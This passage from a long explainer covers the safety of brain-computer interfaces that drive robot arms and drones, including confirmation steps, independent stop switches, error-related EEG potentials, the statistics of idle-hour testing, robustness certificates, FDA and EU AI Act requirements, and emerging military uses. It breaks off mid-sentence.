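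An operator who gives a command through a brain implant would do better to confirm it with a different signal, such as her gaze or a facial movement. Tiredness may affect both the implant signal and the confirming one, but a shifted electrode in her brain will not change what an eye tracker records.

### A household robot that asks before it plans

In August 2026, China Mobile and Tianjin University exhibited a robot system with a confirmation step between decoding and action. The only description is *脑控机器人正在走进现实* (2026), an article that China Mobile's Hangzhou research centre supplied to the news site Xinhuanet.

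The user wears an EEG device and gives commands by looking at flickering targets or imagining movements. A decoder turns the signal into a goal-level command, such as "fetch a glass of water". Once the command is confirmed, the robot uses its cameras to find the object and divides the task into steps, and a separate control system moves the joints. The robot reports its progress to the user as it works. Because the decoder is separate from the robot's body, it can command either a wheeled robot with an arm, intended for jobs such as helping with meals and fetching medicine, or a robot dog that carries things between rooms.

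The user confirms the command before the robot moves, which is a sensible time to catch a misread command. But the robot has not yet located anything either, so the confirmation cannot catch later mistakes. A user who correctly confirms "fetch my medicine" has not approved the particular box that the robot then selects using its camera. For medicine, the robot should show her the box and ask again.

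China Mobile does not explain how the user confirms. If she confirms by looking at another flickering target, the confirmation has the same weakness as a second "yes" from the same decoder. The company also gives no error rates, so the demonstration shows where a confirmation step can be placed but not how many mistakes it prevents.

### A stop that bypasses the decoder

Once the arm is moving, limiting its speed and force reduces the harm it can do, without any action by the operator. At half the speed, the arm carries a quarter of the energy into a collision. A force limit makes the motors give way when the arm pushes too hard against something. This can keep the arm from crushing the operator's hand, but not from spilling coffee.

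She also needs a way to stop the arm, and here a shared decoder does even more damage than it does to a confirmation. In the example with good and bad sessions, 84% of the wrong commands come from the bad sessions. When the arm is doing something she did not ask for, the decoder is therefore probably in a bad state, and the chance that it will also misread her stop command is

0.0089 / 0.05 ≈ 18%

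although its average error rate is 5%. A separate switch that fails 5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the decoder, still fails only 5% of the time in this situation. To keep this advantage, the switch must connect to the arm's motor controller directly. If it sends its signal through the program that interprets her commands, a crash in that program disables both.

A stop channel can also be more sensitive than a command channel, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few seconds. Our operator could use a switch beside her head or a firm jaw clench that a muscle sensor detects. She could also say "stop", though a speech recogniser might miss the word while her visitor was talking.

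Designers must also decide what a stop command does. If a robotic arm is bringing a cup of coffee to the operator's mouth, cutting the power could make it drop the cup. Freezing the arm is safe while the cup is over the table, but if coffee is already pouring onto the operator's chin, the arm should tilt the cup upright and back away.

Some operators, such as people with advanced ALS who can't move their face or control their eyes, have no second channel, so every command they give depends on the same brain recording. A carer can hold a stop button, but then the operator can't use the arm alone. The arm can also be set to move only while the operator keeps imagining the movement, so that it stops if she relaxes or the signal disappears. This takes sustained effort, and the arm won't stop if the decoder keeps outputting "go".

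The machine can also stop itself. Sultan and colleagues designed their supervising program to abort a movement if one of its checks fails. Limits on how far and how long the arm may move after one command also stop it automatically. Neither the checks nor the limits can detect that the operator has changed her mind.

### Making actions reversible

Undoing an action works best when designers prepare for it. A robotic arm should record where it picked up a cup so that it can return the cup without new instructions. A software agent should save the old version of a file before changing it. The undo command must also be reversible, because the decoder can misread that command too.

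Many tasks become safer if the irreversible step comes last. An agent can find the address, write the email and attach the document, then wait before sending. An arm can carry a cup across the table and pause a hand's width from the operator's mouth. Until then a mistake wastes only time, so the machine can work quickly and ask for confirmation once, just before the irreversible step. Holding a sent email for 30 seconds similarly gives the operator time to cancel it.

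### Error-related potentials

All these methods require the operator to do something when she notices a mistake, but her brain also responds without any effort. This response, called an error-related potential, is a change in EEG that occurs whether she made the error herself or watched a machine make it. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work showing that a computer can detect the response after a single error, without averaging over many. The machine can use it to correct the current action or to adjust its behaviour to make fewer mistakes later.

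In Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, people watched a robot arm suddenly stop following their commands. On average, their EEG showed a small negative peak about 250 milliseconds later, a large positive one at 350 and a broad negative one at 570. The response is strongest over the middle of the head, towards the front.

Using the brain's response to a mistake to stop a machine spares the operator from having to act, but it does not make the machine stop sooner. The response comes only after the operator has seen the mistake, and it takes time to measure. In one robot experiment, the computer collected 800 milliseconds of EEG and needed another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel about 41 cm in that time, before it began to brake.

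### Correcting a robot called Baxter

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes that experiment. A light showed the person which of two objects was correct. Baxter, a robot made by Rethink Robotics, chose one at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. If the computer detected an error-related potential, Baxter switched to the other object before reaching forward. This preview gave the slow EEG measurement time to finish.

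Five people controlled the robot live, and the team analysed data from four of them, leaving out one who had been meditating. On the recordings from these four, the program classified 64% of trials correctly, compared with 56% by chance, and the live results were lower. Baxter reaches for the right object only when the classification is correct. A robot that ignored the EEG and kept its first choice would have been right 70% of the time. The experiment showed that the signal exists and that a robot can respond to it live, but the corrections would have made the robot choose the right object less often.

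The program's mistakes produced a more promising result. When the program misread the person and Baxter turned away from the correct object, the person's brain produced a second response, about twice as large as the first. A program recognised this second response in recordings with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance, but the team did not use it live. A robot could use the response to undo a mistaken correction if it moved slowly enough for the second measurement.

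The team changed the design in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018). Baxter now pretended to drill at one of three points on a model aircraft body, again with a 70% chance of choosing correctly. If the computer detected an error response, the robot stopped and signalled for help instead of switching targets by itself. The supervisor then flicked her wrist left or right to move a light between the targets, and Baxter resumed when she had made no gesture for 3.5 seconds. Another program checked her forearm muscles 80 times a second, so she could also interrupt the robot at any time if the EEG missed a mistake.

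Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) report in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* that the Baxter robot ended at the correct target in 97.3% of trials. EEG detection was only about 54% accurate, so the muscle signals probably account for most of that success. This is a strong argument for a second channel, but the study tested seven people, all of whom could move their hands.

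### Mistakes during continuous movement

Baxter's mistakes came at known moments, so the computer had to examine only the EEG that followed. An operator who steers an arm continuously can notice a problem at any time, so the computer has to search the whole recording.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 15 people who steered a robot arm by moving one hand. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped responding and rose by 5 cm. In 70% of these trials, the program detected an error response, so the arm came down and the person regained control. The program raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the normal trials.

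Those normal trials lasted only about two seconds. If false alarms came independently at the same rate, a ten-second movement would have about a 51% chance of containing at least one. The team hid the false alarms from participants to keep the experiment running smoothly. The 70% is also generous, since it includes any detection between the fault and the end of the trial, which could be several seconds later.

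In a follow-up, *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) tested eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without, using a program trained on data from the earlier participants. Without any calibration, it worked better than chance for 11 of the 16. But four of the eight injured participants produced no clear error response. For three of the five people whose results were at chance level, a program trained on their own data would not have helped either. An operator should therefore check that she produces a usable signal before relying on it. Some people with severe paralysis do, as in an experiment the paper cites by Spüler and colleagues, where detecting the error response improved BCI performance for six people with ALS.

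Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020) noted in *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* that few researchers had studied whether the response remains detectable while she is busy controlling the machine, especially with interfaces that give continuous feedback.

Recent accuracy figures are higher but harder to interpret. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, asked 12 healthy adults to watch a computer-controlled figure move through a maze and press a button when it took a wrong turn. Their best program was 91% accurate when tones and vibrations agreed with what people saw, and 86% when both contradicted it. But the team aligned the error recordings to the button press and the other recordings to the moment the figure reached a junction. The program could therefore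 have learned to recognise the brain activity of pressing a button, which would not help an operator who cannot press one.

### What a detected error should trigger

The base rate matters for error detection as it does for false activations. Suppose an arm carries out 100 actions, 5 of them wrong, and the detector catches 80% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones. It catches

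5 × 0.80 = 4 errors

and cancels

95 × 0.10 = 9.5 correct actions

so only about 30% of its alarms are justified. Laboratory studies make detectors look more useful than this. According to Achanccaray and colleagues, most of the robots in the 13 studies they reviewed made mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. With 30 wrong actions in 100, the same detector would catch 24 and cancel 7 correct ones, and 77% of its alarms would be justified.

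Whether cancelling saves time overall depends on how long mistakes and repeated commands take. If a wrong cup wastes 60 seconds and repeating a cancelled command takes 10, the detector saves 240 seconds and wastes 95. If a wrong cup wastes only 20 seconds, the detector saves 80 seconds and still wastes 95.

Asking the operator takes less time than cancelling the action. If each alarm makes the arm pause and ask a 2-second question, the 13.5 alarms add 27 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for asking about all 100 actions. Asking only after alarms misses one of the five mistakes, so it does not replace confirmation before an irreversible action.

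The machine can also respond by slowing down. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) tried this with people who had electrodes in the motor cortex. The researchers trained a program to recognise the brain activity that occurred when a cursor was moving away from its target. Whenever the program detected this activity, it cut the cursor's speed to 30%. The team slowed the cursor rather than stopping it so that users could still see the effect of their commands and correct them.

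Three people used the system live, and all three found the task easier. One improved on every measure, while another already reached nearly every target and so had less room to improve. Slowing the cursor made control a little slower overall. Brain activity changed up to 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move the wrong way, perhaps because people could already tell it was about to go off course.

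Slowing suits an unreliable detector because a false alarm only slows movement briefly. It would also help with a robot arm. At 30% speed, the arm would travel about 7 cm instead of 22 cm during the 450 milliseconds our operator needs to stop it. But Gontier and colleagues' error detector uses the same electrodes as the movement decoder, and both need recalibrating every day, so it is not an independent stop. Their participants also had fixed targets, so the study did not test whether the program would detect a change of mind.

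Unreliable signals are easier to use for training, because a robot can learn from many of them and no single one has to be right. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes a 2015 study that used error responses to teach a robotic arm suitable behaviour, first in simulation and then in reality. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) apply the idea to newer learning methods. Both use EEG recorded from 12 people watching a different robot, so nobody was responding to the learning robot's own actions.

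### Approving without looking

If 95 of every 100 previews are correct, the operator will soon learn that the answer is nearly always "yes". She may then approve without looking, so the confirmation takes 2 seconds without protecting her. The confirmation rule shows when this habituation becomes a problem. If she checks only 60% of the previews, a confirmation to guard against picking the wrong cup saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 seconds on average, which is less than the 2 seconds it takes.

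An operator produces an error-related potential only when she notices a mistake, so these signals do not solve this problem. Achanccaray and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, people guided a robot through a large virtual maze, and some became bored in the second half and had smaller error responses. In the other, people controlled a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their responses to unexpected stops were weaker when the mental load was heavier. The automatic check is therefore less reliable when the operator is bored or distracted, which is also when she is most likely to approve a wrong preview.

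The simplest remedy is for the machine to ask for confirmation only when an action is doubtful or a mistake would be serious. The operator then has fewer chances to form the habit of approving without checking, and a larger share of the previews she sees will be wrong, so she has more reason to look.

Confirming an action can also require the operator to look. Instead of answering "yes", she could select the cup she wants from pictures that change places each time. She cannot do this correctly by habit, but it takes longer and gives the decoder another choice to misread.

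A machine could also test her attention by occasionally showing a wrong preview on purpose, which it would not carry out even if she approved it. The share she catches would estimate d, and the machine could use that estimate to decide whether its confirmations are still worth the time. She should agree to these tests beforehand, and they should be rare, because each one takes her time and looks like a real fault. None of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues summarise tested remedies of this kind, so their value for people who use an assistive arm every day is still unknown.

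## Testing an interface and getting it approved

Most of the studies described so far tested one part of an interface in short sessions, often with healthy volunteers. An operator who takes a robot arm home needs evidence about how the whole system performs over months, including when she doesn't want the arm to move. Testers can gather that evidence in stages, starting with tests that cannot hurt anyone.

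The US Food and Drug Administration's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) advises developers on how to test an interface and get it approved. The advice isn't binding and covers only implants, but much of it also applies to headsets and wristbands.

### Recorded data

Testers use recorded data to measure how often the decoder picks the right command and which commands it confuses. This exposes a decoder that cannot tell the operator's goals apart or has learned something other than her intention. The result depends heavily on how testers split the recordings into training and test data. Neighbouring stretches of signal resemble each other, so if testers divide a session at random, the decoder trains on near-copies of the test data. Training on one session and testing on another is safer.

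Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested three decoders on public EEG recordings of nine people imagining four kinds of movement. Each decoder was trained on one session and identified between 59% and 62% of the movements in another, where guessing would give 25%. Bindra also trained one of the decoders on shuffled labels, which no longer matched the movements, and its accuracy fell to 22%. If its accuracy had stayed high, the decoder must have been getting the answers from something other than the imagined movements.

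Testers should also run the decoder on recordings of people at rest, giving it only the signal that a live machine would have had at each moment.

### Closed-loop trials

Next the operator uses the machine live, at first with an empty plastic cup. Testers record how many tasks she completes, how long each takes, and how many wrong actions the machine starts. They should count the wrong actions she stopped separately from those that ran to the end. An operator who is good at correcting a poor decoder's errors may complete every task, and a score based on completed tasks would not show how much effort the corrections took.

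These trials expose problems caused by the operator's reactions, such as tensing up when the arm moves unexpectedly. Testers can also find out how much of the success is due to her by swapping in another recording, as Li and colleagues did, or by feeding the machine random commands.

### Long idle periods

For this test, the operator agrees to give no commands for several hours. She eats, talks, laughs, watches television and looks at objects the arm could fetch. Testers record false activations per hour. They can count every activation as false, without asking what she intended, because she has agreed to give no commands.

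In the first runs, the motors can stay off while the software logs each time the arm would have moved. Later runs need the arm switched on so that they include the operator's reactions to its movements. Testers should report unintended movements per hour, because a troublesome rate looks small when given per window of data.

### Changes of mind

A machine can pass all these tests and still fail to respond when the operator changes her mind. Testers can check for this by giving her a reason to reconsider after the arm has started moving. For example, a screen beside the cups might show that the coffee is cold, early in the reach on some trials and late on others. She then cancels the command or switches to water.

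Testers should compare the last moment at which the operator can reliably cancel an action with the moment it becomes irreversible. If she can cancel until the arm is 10 cm from the cup, the design is probably good enough for fetching it. If she can't stop the arm once the cup starts to tilt, the design isn't safe for drinking. Testers should time cancelling and switching separately, because the evidence the interface has already collected that she wants coffee can delay a switch to water.

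Reading a message on a screen takes time, so it makes the operator look slower than she would be if she changed her mind unprompted. Testers can add trials in which she decides for herself whether to switch and tells them afterwards. They will learn whether the arm did what she decided, though not exactly when she decided it.

### Fatigue, drift and lost sensors

To measure the effects of fatigue and drift, testers repeat the earlier tests at the end of a long day and again after several days without recalibration. They compare missed commands, false activations and failed stops with the results from a rested operator and a newly calibrated system. The operator should have only the help she will have at home, because an engineer who adjusts the thresholds every morning would hide the drift.

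For implants, the FDA recommends following participants for at least a year, because electrodes can lose the ability to detect signals and animal studies may not predict how long they last in people. It also expects developers to verify and validate software again after changing it, and to consider the hazards of algorithm updates. If a decoder recalibrates every week, nobody can repeat months of testing each time, so testers have to check the recalibration procedure itself by letting it run many times during the trial.

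Sensors also fail outright, as when an electrode comes loose, a wire breaks or a battery runs down. Bindra simulated such faults by altering the input data for one of the EEG decoders. That decoder had identified 59% of movements correctly when the signal was intact.

| Change to the signal | Accuracy | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Channels lost, severity 0.10 | 44% | 42% |
| Channels lost, severity 0.25 | 35% | 60% |
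| Channels lost, severity 0.50 | 31% | 65% |
| Amplitude halved | 30% | 64% |
| Strong random noise | 29% | 69% |

Severity presumably means the share of channels lost, in which case losing 10% of the channels changed 40% of the decisions. The decoder had no option to withhold a decision, so it kept selecting one of the four movements even when its accuracy was close to chance.

The faults were simulated at the decoder's input, and a real cap may fail differently. Testers should also unplug sensors while the arm is running, and measure how long the machine takes to detect the fault and whether it stops safely. FDA similarly asks developers to ensure, through their risk analysis, that the failure of any single component does not create an unacceptable risk.

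### Use at home

The last stage of testing takes place in the operator's home. FDA considers home testing important because laboratory conditions may not show the risks and benefits patients will experience. At home, for example, a dog might knock the cable or a visitor might move the cups. The measures include hours of use, unintended actions and their consequences, and how often a carer had to step in.

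Testers also evaluate the carer, who may have to attach electrodes, start the system and call a doctor. The FDA recommends assessing the carer's safety and ability to help, and whether the training worked.

Long recordings also create a privacy problem. In a separate experiment, Bindra used a program trained to recognise emotions from the EEG of 15 people. A second program could identify the person from the first program's internal activity in 48% of cases, compared with 7% by guessing, even though the recordings came from a different session. Someone may therefore be able to identify a participant from a home log that contains no names. Deleting some of the person-specific information lowered the identification rate by 18 percentage points without making the emotions harder to recognise.

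### How many quiet hours are enough

Suppose the arm has gone ten hours without a false activation. The operator would like to know how often she should expect one. If false activations occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

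r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If testers see no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about three divided by the number of hours tested. After ten hours without an error, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3 an hour, or about one every three hours and 20 minutes. To show that it is below one in 100 hours, they need 300 hours without an error.

A single false activation does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer.

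| False activations seen | Upper bound on the hourly rate | Hours needed to show fewer than one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 |

Before they start, testers have to choose the length of the test and how many false activations to allow. If they extend the test whenever a false activation spoils it, they give a bad system extra chances to pass. A very good arm that averages one false activation per 1,000 hours would fail about one time in four in a 300-hour test that allows none. It would fail only 8% of the time if testers planned for 474 hours and allowed one false activation.

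Published tests of idle time are far shorter. The speech detector built by Silva and colleagues made no false detections during 63 minutes of reading and listening, but 300 hours is about 285 times as long. A short test can still be enough to reject a system. An arm that makes 10.8 false activations an hour, the rate estimated earlier for NeuroCommitSSM, would almost certainly make at least one in the first hour.

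Home use can provide enough hours for testing. Casey Harrell used his speech implant for an average of 9.5 hours a day, which adds up to 300 hours in about a month, and he had used it for more than 3,800 hours by the time UC Davis Health reported on it. But ordinary use counts as testing only if someone records which outputs the user did not intend.

The rule works for trials as well as hours. If a stop command works 60 times in a row, it may still fail up to 5% of the time. The augmented-reality robot carried out 146 actions, so a fault that never appeared among them could still affect about 2% of actions.

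The rule is too optimistic because real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a decoder is used for ten hours a day and works perfectly on most days, but on one day in 30 the electrodes shift and it makes ten false activations. It averages one false activation every 30 hours, more than three times the limit. If the errors were independent, it would have almost no chance of getting through 300 hours without one. Because they all fall on bad days, a 30-day test has a 36% chance of missing them. It helps to treat the day as the unit, in which case 30 clean days show only that fewer than one day in ten is bad.

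Differences between people can also make test results misleading. Testing 100 people for three hours each could show a low average misfire rate even though one person's decoder misfires every day.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Testing for hundreds of hours is expensive, so a mathematical guarantee that small disturbances cannot do much harm would be attractive. Such a guarantee is called a robustness certificate. The kind that Bindra examined relies on a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a decoder's output can react to a change in its input. If the signal x changes by some disturbance δ no larger than ε, then the output m changes by at most L times ε:

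‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ Lε

The bars stand for size. To find a safe value for L, an engineer works out the largest amplification each layer of the network can produce and multiplies the results. The true amplification is usually much smaller, because the signal that one layer amplifies most seldom comes out in the form that the next layer amplifies most.

This guarantee limits how far the decoder's scores can move, and a small movement may be enough to change the decision. Suppose the decoder gives coffee a score of 2.0 and water a score of 1.5, that L is 40 and that ε is 0.25. The certificate then allows the scores to move by up to 10. If coffee loses 0.3 and water gains 0.3, the arm fetches water, and the certificate still holds. To guarantee the decision, the gap between the scores would have to be larger than √2 × Lε, or about 14. (The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other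 rises.)

Bindra tested this on the nine people's recordings with a program that searched for the small change to each signal that would do the most damage. With ε at 0.25, the main decoder's accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, from 59% to about 34%. With ε at 1, it fell to 3%, far worse than guessing. The certificate passed for every person at every level.

The certificate could hardly have failed, because if L is a valid upper limit, the scores cannot move further than Lε, whatever happens to accuracy. Bindra accepts this and calls the result a gap rather than a contradiction. The stricter check, which compares the difference between the scores with √2 × Lε, did give a warning, since it could not guarantee any decision at any level of disturbance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a loose certificate, but a method with a tighter estimate of L might guarantee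 some decisions.

Bindra also says the gap is independent of the decoder's design, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Two older kinds of decoder lost 24 and 33 points under the same attack, which shows that all three are fragile, but Bindra did not calculate certificates for the older two.

Most of the test plan would still be needed even with a tight certificate, which guarantees only that a decision will not change when the signal changes by at most ε. If the decoder misread the original signal, it will make the same mistake throughout that range. The certificate does not protect against larger drift, or against a passing thought that produces the same signal as a command. It also does not help an operator who changes her mind while the arm is moving and wants the output to change.

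### Deliberate interference

Someone might disturb the signals on purpose. A survey by López Bernal and colleagues, which Bindra cites, groups possible attacks by the stage at which they occur, from recording the signal to giving the user feedback. In Bindra's experiment, a program that could optimise each change against the decoder produced the damaging changes. The experiment shows which changes a decoder can't withstand, but not whether an outsider could produce them in a working implant.

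The defences against attacks overlap with those for ordinary faults. Strong random noise did as much damage as the attack at 0.25, and in both cases the machine should stop safely if the signal no longer resembles its training data. Developers also have to protect the connections between the parts. The FDA asks for cybersecurity information and for tests of whether the complete system works alongside other wireless equipment. A stop switch adds protection only if it doesn't depend on the link under attack.

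### Where approval stands

In the United States, a company needs one permission to test an implant and another to sell it. FDA generally treats implanted BCIs as significant-risk devices, so a company must get an exemption before testing one in people. Feasibility studies come first. Neuralink's *UAE-PRIME*, for instance, is meant to assess its implant's initial safety and functionality. A pivotal trial follows, which should test a hypothesis stated in advance and follow a fixed statistical plan.

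Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had authorised its pivotal LINK trial, in which adults with ALS who have little or no use of their hands will use the implant to control digital devices. Engadget quotes the company's aim of "functional outcomes that improve independence in daily life". Participants need a reliable carer and should expect to take part for about 24 months. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink did not say how many people will take part, and that even a successful trial would not automatically allow it to sell the device.

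To sell its implant in the United States, Neuralink needs premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批* (2026) cites a US commission's estimate that this review could take 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for every participant to finish, it is unlikely to sell the implant there before about 2030.

China's regulator has gone further, approving the NEO implant for sale on 13 March 2026 as a Class III device. According to BrainFacts' *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (2026), the approval covers only people aged 18 to 60 who have partial paralysis from a neck injury and can still move their upper arms to some extent. Requiring some arm movement may also make the implant safer, because a user may be able to pull her hand away if the glove NEO controls closes by mistake.

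The evidence behind the approval includes 32 cases, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). A complication that affected none of 32 patients could still affect up to 9% of future patients. BrainFacts also describes one patient who used NEO at home for nine months to eat, drink and move objects. That is a long test for this field, but it involved only one person, and NEO's own team reported it in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

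### Whether trials count unintended actions

Trials produce enough hours of use to measure rare errors. If 20 people used an implant for five hours a day over a year, they would accumulate 36,500 hours, enough to detect false activations that happen once in several thousand hours. Investigators will learn the rate only if false activations are among the trial's endpoints, the results they commit to measuring.

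LINK's exact endpoints are not yet public, according to Takvim's *Sadece düşünerek bilgisayar kullanacaklar*. The FDA generally advises recording every adverse event as a safety endpoint, including those related to the surgery, the implant and the device it controls. A scald from a robot arm would count, and a bruise from an arm that started by itself might too. But if an arm reaches for a cup when the operator didn't intend it to, and the operator stops it in time, nobody is harmed and the event could easily go unrecorded. An email that the software sent by mistake may not look like a medical event.

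The other main endpoint measures whether the device works. FDA wants it to reflect a difference that matters to patients, but its advice on endpoints doesn't mention false activations or failed stops. A device could therefore meet both endpoints by improving someone's independence and injuring no one, even if it acted several times a day without a command. Companies can add measures of these errors, and FDA asks developers to account for software hazards when a program controls a wheelchair or an artificial arm.

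FDA suggests that trials include only people who can communicate by speech or typing, and considers dependence on a ventilator a possible reason to exclude someone. These precautions are sensible in a trial of brain surgery, but they mean that participants will usually have another way to tell a carer that the machine has made a mistake. People with advanced ALS who have lost every other way to communicate need such a device most, and a low rate of harm among the participants may not carry over to them.

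After a random sample of actions, perhaps one in 20 so that the questions don't become a burden, the software could easily ask the operator whether she meant what it did. Investigators could then estimate the number of unintended actions per hour of use, including those that did no harm. They would still need to log every stop and undo to catch rare errors, because a sample of one in 20 would miss most of them.

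### The EU AI Act and the stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and avoid trusting it automatically. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button "or a similar procedure".

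The requirement for a safe state suits a robot arm, which might drop a cup of hot coffee if it simply lost power.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the interface is for. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs assessment by an outside body. These laws cover medical devices, so the decoder in an implant would normally qualify, as would most medical headsets that use AI to control a robot. A wristband or headset sold for games would not qualify merely because it reads muscle or brain signals, although using it to recognise emotions could make it high-risk. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 would not apply directly to a system that brakes when it detects a driver's intention.

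The duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as emotion recognition and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices, but the Digital Omnibus law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The date for medical devices may change again, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a part of the Act where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. EU law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

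Article 14 sets no time within which the machine must stop, and it doesn't require the stop command to bypass the decoder. Both omissions are central for an operator with paralysis. A provider might argue that imagining "stop" is a similar procedure to pressing a button. In the earlier example, after the decoder caused a wrong action, it misread the stop command 18% of the time. An assessor should ask how often the stop command fails during faults, because its average failure rate would be much lower.

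### Standards

Technical standards could settle such details, but the established ones deal mainly with other hazards. FDA refers developers to ISO 14971 for managing risk, IEC 60601-1 for electrical safety and ISO 14708-3 for implanted nerve stimulators. Companies use ISO 14971 to identify hazards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they must decide for themselves how many false activations an hour are acceptable for a robot arm.

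China has started with a terminology standard for BCI medical devices, YY/T 1987–2025, which came into force in January 2026, according to Conventus Law. The law firm also reports that the authorities published draft guidance in March on classifying and naming the devices. Agreed terms would help because research teams now report false activations per trial, per window or per minute, and often don't say how long the operator was idle. A performance standard could require test reports to state the number of false activations, the idle hours and days observed, the number of people tested, and the 95% upper bound on each person's false activation rate.

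## Drones, weapons and responsibility for the action

If a soldier's BCI sends a drone to attack the wrong building, investigators have to work out whether he gave the command, whether the decoder misread him, and whether he had time to stop the attack. They can't simply take his word for it, because his answer could decide whether he goes to prison. An operator whose robot arm brings the wrong cup can also say whether she asked for it, but little depends on her answer.

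### What armed forces want and what they have

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded much of the work on steering aircraft with a BCI. In 2015 a paralysed woman with an implant steered a simulated F-35 fighter. Tucker reports in *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) that DARPA later extended this to several simulated aircraft at once. The agency limited implants to volunteers with a medical need because of the risks of surgery. For healthy soldiers, it wanted a device they could put on and take off like a headset.

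In 2018 DARPA announced a programme to develop nonsurgical brain-machine interfaces, called Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names six research teams, which planned to record or stimulate neurons using light, ultrasound, and electric or magnetic fields. The Johns Hopkins team wanted to detect brain activity from tiny changes in the path of light through the tissue. Battelle planned to deliver small particles to the neurons without surgery. The particles would turn the neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones that a device outside the head could read. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes the target as a portable device, far more precise than EEG, that reads from and writes to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds.

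Al Emondi, who managed the programme, expected drones, AI and cyber operations to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing tools. He hoped a better interface would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". DARPA now lists N3 as complete, but its page gives no results. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* quotes a last update that a team had begun testing on people. Geo News calls the programme secret, although DARPA had announced it publicly. Neither source shows whether any team met the target.

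On 10 February 2026 Alona Barnea, who directs neurotechnology at Israel's Defense Ministry, told a conference in Tel Aviv, "We are working on using the brain to communicate with drones," according to The Jerusalem Post. She wants commanders to give orders by eye movement, hand motion or brain activity, without taking their hands off a weapon. An eye tracker or muscle sensor might achieve much of this more reliably than EEG. The article, an opinion piece, also describes AI "digital twins" that would predict a commander's intent before he had fully put it into words for himself. If they worked as described, they would act on decisions he had not finished making. The article does not quote Barnea on digital twins or report any test of them.

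The best-documented recent demonstration comes from NeuroDoctrine, a start-up founded this year. In late September, an operator in Manchester flew three small commercial drones while wearing an EEG headband, with his hands in his pockets. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) explains that the operator triggers a pre-programmed task, which the drone then carries out by itself. The company claims 98% accuracy, a delay of less than 300 milliseconds and more than 500 systems per operator, but has published no test data for these figures. Calibration takes about six hours for each new person. Researchers at Arizona State University had already shown one person controlling up to four small robots in 2016, so the number of drones was not a breakthrough.

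Cerebionics, another start-up, has spent months testing its EEG interface with users in Ukraine, according to Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026), which draws on an interview with the founder, Agnessa Pedersen. She wants to connect the interface to drones, ground vehicles and command software. She had earlier tried sensor gloves, but moved closer to the brain because "intent comes slightly before execution". Detecting intent early is attractive for a weapon but also risky, because the operator can still change his mind before acting.

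None of this shows that an army has a working system in the field. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states in its introduction that the United States and China are field-testing BCIs, but it identifies no such test. Three months later, in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) judged that military use was at a very early stage and that much of the research was confined to laboratories in a few countries. Their judgement fits the public evidence better. They still consider the control of uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable military uses of BCIs.

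### Five hundred machines and one person

Suppose an operator really had 500 drones and needed five seconds to check each one, just long enough to look at its camera picture and see what it was about to do. Checking all of them once would take

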